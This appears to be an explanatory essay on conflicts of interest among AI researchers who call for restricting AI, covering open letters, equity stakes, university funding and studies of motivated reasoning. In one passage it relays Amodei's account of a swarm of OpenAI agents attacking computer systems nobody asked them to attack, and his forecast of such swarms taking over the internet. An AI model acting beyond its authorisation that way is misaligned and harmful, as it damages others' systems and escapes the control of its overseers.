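# Conflicts of interest among AI researchers who call for restrictions on AI development

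## Who has called for restrictions, and why their interests matter

Since 2023, many of the people who build artificial intelligence have asked governments, or one another, to slow or limit its development. They know more about these systems than almost anyone else, but many of them also have salaries, shares or reputations that depend on the systems, so they could lose a lot from a restriction. A few might gain if their employers could comply with new rules more easily than smaller rivals. Researchers who work on AI safety also have a stake, because they tend to get more money and attention when the danger looks serious. Researchers who dismiss the danger while being paid by an AI company have a stake too. Anyone who wants to know whether AI needs restricting has to listen to all of them and decide how much their interests should count.

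Much of the argument is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. An *AGI timeline* is an estimate of how long it will take for AGI to exist. *Capabilities research* shortens that timeline by enabling AI systems to do more, while safety research aims to keep the systems under control. *Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

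### Kinds of restriction

A restriction is any rule that slows, conditions or forbids AI development, and proposals vary widely. The mildest is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish or report certain facts, such as its own assessment of a new model's risks. In an audit, outsiders do the checking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours intensive audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators should have the same access as employees, examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. He compares these evaluators to the regulatory supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

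Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. A compute cap limits the computing power used in training. In a coordinated slowdown, several companies or countries agree to move more slowly, so that none falls behind by slowing down alone. A pause stops some kind of training for a set period. A ban forbids it permanently or until developers meet stated conditions.

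### The main calls, 2023 to 2026

- 22 March 2023. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. If the labs would not, governments should impose a moratorium. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, signed a week later, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.
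- 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, to the effect that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, by the count of Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They asked for no restriction.
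- 22 October 2025. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did some researchers at the frontier developers and, according to the Future of Life Institute, many people from outside AI.
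- 28 July 2026. Employees of frontier AI companies, 1,171 of them in an early count, put their names to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They requested that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and so did Amodei.
- September 2026. Amodei wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He asked for embedded evaluators at every frontier developer and committed Anthropic to accepting them. He also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to speed, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

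These requests are often weaker than the headlines about them. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported the July letter as an appeal to slow down. The letter asks only for the means to slow down, to use "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also found no call for a stop or a pause. A signature on a joint letter shows only that the signatory accepted its minimum request, and individual signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously that coordination might be needed.

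The October 2025 statement has the opposite problem, because its wording is stronger than at least one signatory's interpretation of it. According to The Decoder, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He has a point, since a prohibition that lapses once developers have shown their systems to be safe works much like a licence with a very demanding test. But the statement also requires public support before the prohibition is lifted, and laboratory results cannot provide that.

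Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. Two months after that proposal, he signed the extinction statement. By November 2026 he was outlining a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. These positions don't contradict one another, but describing him only as someone who calls for restrictions would be misleading.

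On the whole, the frontier employees' joint letter asked for much less than the statement that anyone could sign. Their stakes may have made them timid. They may also have had a better idea of what a government could do, or settled for a sentence that a thousand colleagues at competing firms would accept. We can't tell which from the texts alone.

### What a conflict of interest is

The idea of a conflict of interest has been worked out with some care in medicine, where ties between researchers and drug companies are widespread. Dennis Thompson's 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Understanding financial conflicts of interest*, gave a definition that others still build on. As quoted by Spevick (2003) in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, it describes a conflict as "a set of conditions" in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's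 judgment about a primary one.

A committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on Thompson's work for a 2009 report. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest. Changing "tendency" to "risk" is a small revision, but it helps because a risk can be real even when nothing goes wrong.

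The primary interest is whatever a person's professional role obliges them to put first, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor or an accurate account of the danger for an AI researcher who advises the public on it. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues. Most are legitimate, and the committee objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules on conflicts usually concentrate on money. The committee says this is because money is easier to measure and regulate, and denies that it is necessarily more corrupting than other interests. In AI, a safety researcher who owns no shares may still have staked a career on the danger being real, and a professor who has spent decades defending a technology may find it hard to call for limits on it.

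How much influence counts as undue is a matter of judgment, but the committee says that the interest need not be large and may influence people without their noticing.

When two duties each have a claim to come first, the committee calls this a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest. Its example is a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease secret but must also protect the people around that patient. An engineer who has promised an employer confidentiality but sees something the public ought to know is in much the same position. If the engineer holds shares that would fall in value when the news came out, they have a conflict of interest as well.

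According to the committee, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced the person, and saying that someone has one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Researchers who take the phrase as an insult and reply that money would never sway them misunderstand this, as do critics who treat a stake as proof of bad faith. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, avoids this mistake. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell its shares to the public.

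### When a speaker's motive bears on the claim

An *ad hominem* argument is directed at the speaker instead of the claim. In its bias form, the critic points out that the speaker stands to gain from being believed. It is a fallacy to conclude from this that the claim is false, since many profitable claims are true. But it can be sound to conclude that the speaker's word alone should count for less, if the listener was relying on it.

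A speaker's interests matter more when listeners cannot check the claim for themselves. Amodei argued against the 2023 pause on the grounds that researchers could have learned little from the models available then. Someone who knows the technical literature can compare what safety researchers learned from those models with what they have learned from later ones, and Amodei's shareholding has no bearing on the comparison. His claim that AI now speeds up the building of AI inside his own company is harder to check, because most of the evidence is inside Anthropic. The same problem applies to the July signatories' remark that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Outsiders mostly have to take such claims on trust, and when they do, it is reasonable for them to ask what the speakers gain or lose by making them.

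Many claims can be only partly checked. Amodei relies heavily on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He refers readers to an investigation by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, so they don't have to take his word for the facts. He then predicts that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. That prediction is his own judgment, and readers who cannot assess it themselves have to decide how much to trust him.

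The same distinction applies to claims made by opponents of restrictions. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building such systems himself. LeCun also argued that today's language models are heading for a technological dead end. The charge of dishonesty, even if true, is not evidence about whether AGI is dangerous. Experiments can test the claim about language models. LeCun's employment by a competitor of Anthropic does not make that claim wrong, but it is a reason not to accept it on his authority.

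The Institute of Medicine's committee gave several reasons to consider professionals' finances as well as their work. It was answering doctors who wanted to be judged on their work alone, an objection AI researchers might also raise. Many of the people affected by a professional's decision cannot judge whether it was right, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions also have respectable reasons on each side, so whether others accept the result depends on whether they trust the person who made the decision. These points also apply to AI policy, and the one about timing is especially important if the feared harm is a catastrophe. The committee also thinks it impractical to investigate what really motivated someone, because the inquiry would be intrusive and slow and would seldom reach a reliable answer.

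Another way to deal with a speaker whose motives are in doubt is to make the speaker's claims easier to check. Embedded evaluators would help with this. If outsiders could confirm what a company says about its own models, the company's motives would matter less, though people would then have to ask who pays the evaluators.

### Two senses of credibility

"Credible" can mean that a speaker deserves belief or that a speaker gets it. *Evidential credibility* is how much a person's saying something should raise a listener's confidence that it is true. Probability theory gives it a simple form:

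odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance the speaker would say it if it were true ÷ chance the speaker would say it if it were false)

If an executive would warn of danger whether or not there was any, because the warning makes the product sound powerful, the warning should not change the listener's odds in either direction. People who make the crude ad hominem argument mistakenly count such a warning as evidence against the danger. A speaker who loses something by giving a warning is less likely to give it without believing it, which is one reason people took notice when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI companies were gambling with human lives. But sincere people can be wrong, so how much a warning should change the listener's odds depends on the speaker's judgment as well as their honesty.

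*Persuasive credibility* is how far an audience in fact believes a speaker. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, describe work by Cain and colleagues in which disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes raised an audience's trust in an expert rather than lowering it. Disclosure could also ease experts' consciences and make them feel freer to exaggerate. When both happen, the audience believes the expert more even though the expert's claims are less reliable.

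Hagendorff and Meding still want researchers to disclose, and their survey suggests that machine-learning researchers rarely did. They searched the text of 10,772 papers from the field's three main conferences between 2015 and 2019. Among the papers whose authors gave only academic affiliations, roughly 15 to 20 per cent acknowledged a company in some way. In the whole collection, they found three papers with an explicit statement about conflicts of interest. Because they searched for set phrases, they may have missed disclosures worded differently, and the count doesn't cover papers published after 2019.

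## What AI researchers stand to lose if development is restricted

Few machine-learning researchers declare their interests, so outsiders have to piece them together from company accounts, acknowledgements and CVs. Researchers stand to lose the most money at the frontier developers, where much of their pay comes as shares.

### Pay and shares

Frontier developers grant their staff shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price. These grants vest in instalments, usually over several years, and employees who leave early normally give up the part they don't yet own.

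OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, which relays figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. That was around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). About £168 million of this was in share awards and £87 million in wages, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). Roughly two thirds of their pay therefore depends on what investors think OpenAI is worth.

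Anthropic's employees have even more at stake. When the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, its staff together held $232 billion, or about $44 million per worker, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Early hires hold far more and recent ones far less. Weinberg calculates in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee granted options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once they vest. Anthropic has not disclosed what individuals own. The widely repeated estimate that about 600 employees hold at least $100 million comes from a private marketplace's model, which Reuters could not verify, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

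These employees also cannot quickly sell all their shares. They could sell 10 per cent on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the first results. After that, most must schedule their sales at least 30 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Someone who sells the maximum both times still has 55 per cent of the original holding, and its value will move with any news about regulation.

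Anthropic has told investors that government action could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that is right, the speed limits Amodei has proposed for automated AI research would restrict what investors are paying for.

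The richest employees don't necessarily have the strongest motive to oppose restrictions. Someone with $50 million who loses 40 per cent of it still has $30 million and can live much as before. A far smaller loss may matter more to a new hire with a mortgage. A serious accident could also wreck the share price, so a shareholder who believes the danger is real has a financial reason to want some rules. Some early Anthropic employees signed the July letter, as Weinberg notes, although it asked for little that would have cost them anything.

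Many Anthropic employees have promised part of their shares to charity, and Anthropic matches the pledges. A pledge weakens the personal motive, but donors still have a financial interest in the company's value because they want their chosen causes to receive more money.

### What a pause might cost: an invented example

The figures for this researcher and her employer are invented. The company has been worth $500 billion for four years. At the start of each year it gives her shares worth $1 million, and each grant vests in four equal yearly instalments. By the end of the fourth year she has received $4 million in shares and sold none. Of that, $1.5 million is still unvested and $2.5 million has vested: the whole first grant, three quarters of the second, half of the third and a quarter of the fourth.

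If a government pauses the training of new models for two years and investors cut the company's valuation by 40 per cent, to $300 billion, her shares fall to $2.4 million, a paper loss of $1.6 million. If the company also lays her off immediately, she forfeits her unvested shares, by then worth $900,000, and her total loss is $2.5 million.

If she keeps her job, the result depends on how the company sets the size of her next two grants. If it gives her the same number of shares as before, each grant is worth $600,000 instead of $1 million, and she loses another $800,000. If it keeps the dollar value the same, she gets more shares. Those two grants would be worth about $1.67 million each if the valuation returned to $500 billion after the pause, and her older shares would regain everything they had lost. She would be about $1.3 million better off than if the valuation had never moved, provided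 she stayed long enough for the grants to vest.

She may think this understates the cost, because she expected the company to grow. If its valuation would have doubled to $1 trillion without the pause, her first four grants would have been worth $8 million instead of $2.4 million, so the pause would have cost her $5.6 million. Anthropic's valuation has grown much faster than that. The company bought back staff shares in 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, and went public the following year at about $1.5 trillion.

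Unlike shares, options can lose a larger proportion of their value than the fall in the share price. After a 40 per cent fall, an option to buy at today's price would be worth nothing if exercised, while an early employee's option to buy at 52 cents would lose almost exactly 40 per cent of its value. A pause would therefore cost early employees the most money and recent employees the largest proportion of their options' value.

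### Corporate money in universities

Most professors have no grants of this kind, but many have taken money from the companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) tried to find out how many. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry programme that recruited scientists to speak against rules on second-hand smoke.

They listed the 267 tenured and tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They used websites and CVs to record whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They then added ties through company funding for graduate or postdoctoral training and through any work for the companies, including internships and consulting. They marked cases with too little information as "unknown", and the table leaves these out.

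| Faculty | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Direct funding was unknown for 118 computer scientists, so the true share for all computer scientists could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of the 118 had company money, to 73 per cent, if all did. Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise that the rate is higher among people who write about ethics, but their rate is no higher than that of AI faculty in general. Companies seem to have been funding AI research generally, including the work of ethicists. The study also counts a summer internship twenty years ago as a tie, and its sample of four rich universities cannot represent all the others.

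The two researchers say they cannot prove that technology companies intended to influence academics. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to open their files, but nobody had forced technology companies to do the same. The researchers still believe the money distorts research, because professors who need grants will choose questions that funders like. Their data show how common the ties were, but not whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones.

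A company may be able to shift a field's views without changing any scientist's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists who already agree with them and then don't interfere. Those scientists publish more, win promotion and train students, so the field drifts towards their views even though each of them is sincere. If this happens in AI, a professor can truthfully say that a grant never changed their opinion, but the grant may still have helped make that opinion more common.

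Newer studies have counted papers instead of people and found much lower figures. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The company-funded share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year covered. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022. These figures are a lower bound, since authors don't acknowledge all their funding, and they exclude salaries. A professor with one Google grant and thirty publicly funded papers would add to the Abdallas' count but barely change these percentages.

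### Computing power and models

Companies supply more than grants. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) that universities had fallen far behind in building large models, with industry's share rising from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. In 2021, Google's spending on DeepMind alone exceeded all US public funding for non-military AI.

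Aitken and colleagues then sampled 100 papers at random from a leading 2022 conference on language processing to see what this meant for ordinary research. They found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model, almost always one made by a company. They conclude that most researchers in the field would struggle to publish without industry's products, though they don't claim that industry has captured the field.

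The dependence now extends well beyond computer science. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) covers 104,226 papers from many fields, published between 2018 and 2025, that cite large pre-trained models. Only 15 per cent acknowledged any private money, a category that includes charitable foundations. But papers whose authors had cloud credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. This is an association, and researchers who already wanted a closed model may have been the ones who applied for credits. In poorer countries, the share of papers relying on models available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent.

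Restrictions can cut off this access suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, and the company disabled both for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions, Business Standard reports. Any scientist partway through an experiment on either model would have had to wait. But a pause on training new models would leave existing ones running, and a cap on the largest training runs wouldn't affect any run a university could afford. Such a cap might help academics catch up.

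### Jobs and standing

Younger researchers' main financial stake may be their future earnings. About a quarter of AI researchers at five leading research institutions move to industry, according to earlier work that Gnewuch and Ruas cite. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, and in 2025 Meta offered a few senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A restriction that slowed hiring would hurt even students who have never received money from a company, though a survey of grants and past employment would not show that they have a stake.

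Restrictions on capabilities research would also affect how researchers build their reputations. In the sample of 100 conference papers, Aitken and colleagues counted 73 claims to have beaten the best previous result on some test. Company funding is also associated with recognition. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 per cent of company-funded papers became highly cited, against 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Companies may have been good at choosing strong researchers, or the money may have paid for better experiments. Either way, a researcher who has benefited from company funding has something to lose if it stops.

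### Whether a conviction is a conflict of interest

Scholars disagree about whether standing and belief belong in the same category as money. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, writing about medical research in 2016, argued that an intellectual commitment is an interest but not a conflict of interest. They feared that applying the term to beliefs would make it less clear and draw attention away from money, where the evidence of bias is strong. Hagendorff and Meding define an interest more broadly, as a goal tied to financial or non-financial values. Under that definition, researchers would have reason to declare strong commitments alongside their grants.

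A parliamentary committee might ask a professor whether to ban the training of larger models. She owns no shares and has spent thirty years on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI.

Bero and Grundy's position is strong here. The researcher believes in deep learning because she has studied it, and a committee that excluded everyone with firm views would be left with people who knew very little. She cannot get rid of a belief by selling it, as she could a share. If she declared it, the committee would learn nothing that it couldn't learn from her list of publications. The sensible remedy is to invite someone who disagrees with her.

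But under a ban she would lose more than an argument. Students might choose other supervisors, she might receive fewer invitations, and other researchers might come to see her best-known work as the start of a mistake. The Institute of Medicine's committee counted recognition among secondary interests, and her interest in avoiding these losses fits its definition well. It could make her reluctant to accept evidence of danger.

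Both views are easier to apply if we separate what the researcher believes from what she would lose by changing her mind. Her confidence that larger models are safe is part of the judgment the committee asked for, so it cannot also be what distorts that judgment. Her laboratory's future is a separate interest, and she could usefully declare the concrete parts of it, such as pending grants, advisory posts and patents. A safety researcher whose institute depends on public alarm should do the same. These interests don't determine what either researcher will say; Hinton and Bengio built their careers on deep learning and still signed the 2025 call for a prohibition.

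Professors with purely intellectual interests are also rare. Of the 85 AI professors whose histories Abdalla and Abdalla could establish, ten had no financial tie to a large technology company.

### The same pause for four people

Suppose a government imposed a two-year ban on training models larger than today's. An engineer at a frontier developer could lose millions of dollars in share value, though her salary would probably continue because customers would keep paying for existing models. A tenured professor would keep her job and most of her public funding. She could lose company grants, and her students' job prospects could suffer, but she might gain some standing if industry stopped pulling ahead of academic research.

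Two years is a large part of a doctorate. A student working on training ever larger models might have to abandon the topic, and would then look for a job while companies were hiring fewer people. A student who studies how existing models work would be safer, because that research needs less computing power. Academics wrote 11 of the 17 such papers in the sample that Aitken and colleagues examined.

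A pause in AI development would at first have little effect on open-source developers, who adapt models and publish the results for anyone to use. The models they already had would keep working, and they would notice the pause only when companies had nothing new to release. It would affect them much more if the government required a licence to publish powerful models. A company could pay lawyers and testers to obtain one, but a volunteer might have to stop publishing.

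## How a personal stake can change what a researcher believes

An engineer with shares in a frontier developer might oppose a pause in public while privately thinking it wise. But her stake could also affect the belief itself, so that she sincerely concludes that the danger is remote or that a pause would achieve nothing. The argument that this happens to AI researchers runs as follows:

1. Restrictions threaten things that many AI researchers value, such as money, work and standing.
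2. People judge a conclusion more harshly when it threatens something they value.
3. Researchers whose work shortens AGI timelines will therefore tend to underrate the case for restriction.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) writes that a person's career, reputation, funding, prestige and stock options, among other things, may depend on "unobstructed development of AI". Someone with that much at stake, he argues, will find it very difficult to accept that the product may be unsafe and need government regulation. He adds that such people reasonably fear that a small concession would lead to a moratorium or a ban. He calls them very smart and ethical, but thinks they are making a great mistake.

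Yampolskiy likens AI researchers to the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and the oil companies that denied a link with climate change "despite knowing better". But a company that knows better is lying, so these comparisons don't show that a salary changes what anyone believes. He also reports that some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they worried about its effect on research funding. They evidently cared about the money, but they may also have thought the paper was wrong. And he measures scepticism against the consensus of the AI safety community, whose members have their own stake in the danger being real. Psychology provides better support for the claim about threatening conclusions.

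### Motivated reasoning

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In an influential 1990 account, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a case that would persuade a neutral listener. But what they want affects which facts they recall, which questions they ask and how hard they look for flaws as they build that case. An engineer who reads two studies of equal quality, for example, may check the sample size only in the one whose conclusion alarms her.

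People have to convince themselves of what they want to believe, so they have the most room for motivated reasoning when the evidence allows more than one reasonable view. How dangerous AGI would be is such a question, because nobody has lived with machines more capable than people.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues used a lawsuit to study this effect. They gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew they had identical papers. Each guessed the real judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral third party would think fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and lost money for every five minutes they failed to agree. The judge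 had awarded $30,560.

The experiment varied when people learned which side they were on, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some learned it before they read the case papers. Others read the papers and made their guesses first, and learned their side only just before negotiating. If people were merely bargaining hard, the order should have made no difference. But three of the four researchers later reported that biased judgment had caused pairs to fail to settle. Across their series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses about the judge's award averaged almost twice defendants' guesses. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this work, traced the bias to selective evaluation of information, which is close to what the argument about AI researchers requires.

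Most AI researchers are like the people who learned their side first, because they chose a career, and often a company, before they read much about the dangers of AI.

### Auditors and company valuations

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others. Their own valuations of the disputed items also favoured the company, but that difference may have been due to chance. The gap in approvals is modest, but no real client was involved, and the auditors had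 reason to guard against bias. All of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form had "bias" in its title.

The researchers then recruited 112 members of the public and students to act as buyers and sellers of a company, each with an agent. Everyone read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The researchers asked them to be impartial and offered an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation. The panel valued the company at $14 million, while sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

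Some agents had a flat fee, some had a share in the outcome, and some could hope for future business from their client. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. In a third experiment, every agent had a flat fee, and sellers' agents still gave higher valuations than buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Whether agents had got to know their clients or never met them made no significant difference either, so representing one side was apparently enough to shift their valuations.

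If the same is true in AI, a researcher on an ordinary salary who often defends her laboratory could be biased even if she owns no shares. But Moore and colleagues varied payments of a few dollars, so their results can't show that money makes no difference when an employee has tens of millions of dollars in shares.

The comparison with AI has other limits. The experimenters assigned people to sides at random, whereas AI researchers choose their jobs, and someone who already thinks AI is safe is more likely to take a job building it. Any link between stakes and beliefs may therefore arise partly because beliefs influence which jobs people take. The experimenters could also compare participants' answers with a judge's award or an expert valuation. If capabilities researchers and safety researchers give different estimates of the danger, at least one group is wrong, but the difference doesn't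 show which. The experiments make it likely that stakes distort some researchers' views of restriction, but they can't show by how much.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of machines more capable than people, before it was published in 2019. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that he had understood Russell's argument but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". At the time, he still thought that AI research was good for society, given a few adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he carried on with his own project of giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, "somehow looking the other way".

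He had arguments for doing so, which he says are still common among AI researchers. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He expected society to get large benefits long before AI became dangerous. It also seemed difficult to design safety mechanisms for machines nobody could yet describe.

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its successes impressed him more. GPT-4 then showed progress in the kind of reasoning he had thought was missing, probably without any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed the letter asking for a pause, read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an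 AI agent controllable.

He writes that accepting this was hard because it meant questioning his own role and the value of his work. People want to think of themselves as good, so when they suspect that they have contributed to something destructive, they tend to dismiss the thought or find a reassuring argument. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. The magazine also reports that higher salaries in industry had never tempted him. His main stake was his view of himself as a scientist who did good, which a disclosure form for shares and grants does not cover.

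Motivated reasoning may explain less of the delay than his confession suggests. Someone who honestly believes that AGI is centuries away has little reason to change career over it, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new evidence that it was closer. Ordinary learning could explain most of the change. It explains less well why, as he puts it, "it never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. People could already misuse AI, so he could have asked that question however far away AGI was. His search for ChatGPT's failures could fit either explanation, since a good scientist and a threatened one would both have looked for them.

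Bengio's emphasis was different in a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He said that he had known some of the arguments but had not taken them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and he credited love, rather than fear, with changing his course. Having a grandchild is a good reason to care about the danger, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is. Love may have corrected his judgment, but it could also have led him to overestimate the danger.

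Researchers may also resist alarming claims out of professional habit. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard's account of a 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi about nuclear chain reactions. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. An AI researcher with Fermi's idea of caution might underrate the case for restriction even if restriction would not harm her own interests.

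### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

A researcher with a stake may still have good reasons to continue. If Kunda was right, a rationalisation will often sound convincing, because the person who holds it has had to convince themselves. How convincing a reason sounds is therefore a less useful test than whether the researcher still accepts it when it counts against them, and whether they would act differently if it proved false.

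Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, reduced this bias by asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. They repeated the motorcycle lawsuit experiment with 98 business students and gave this instruction to about half the pairs. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $4,676 in those pairs, against $21,783 in the rest. 4 per cent of the pairs given the instruction failed to settle, against 35 per cent of the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

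Researchers could also list the weaknesses in their own reasons for continuing. One common reason is that someone else would do the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer's work this year will bring AGI forward by ten days, and that her replacement's would bring it forward by nine. By leaving, she would delay AGI by one day and give up her whole salary. Her reason is sound if other candidates are almost as good. This is more likely for a junior engineer than for one of the few senior researchers to whom Meta offered hundreds of millions of dollars, since an employer is unlikely to pay that much for someone it could easily replace. Her reason looks like a rationalisation if she says she is replaceable when discussing harm but claims to be indispensable when negotiating her pay. Even if it is sound, it is only a reason not to resign, and she cannot use it to oppose a restriction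 that would stop her replacement too.

Other researchers say safety work needs access to the most capable models. Some of it does, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in those models. Amodei made a similar point against the 2023 pause. But Bengio says his own group uses leading open-weight models. A researcher who gives this reason should therefore be able to name an experiment she could not run on a model anyone can download, and should be spending her time on such experiments. If she mostly does capabilities research, she is using her colleagues' work to justify her own. She should also be able to say when she would stop building and study the models she had, because there will always be a more capable model to build.

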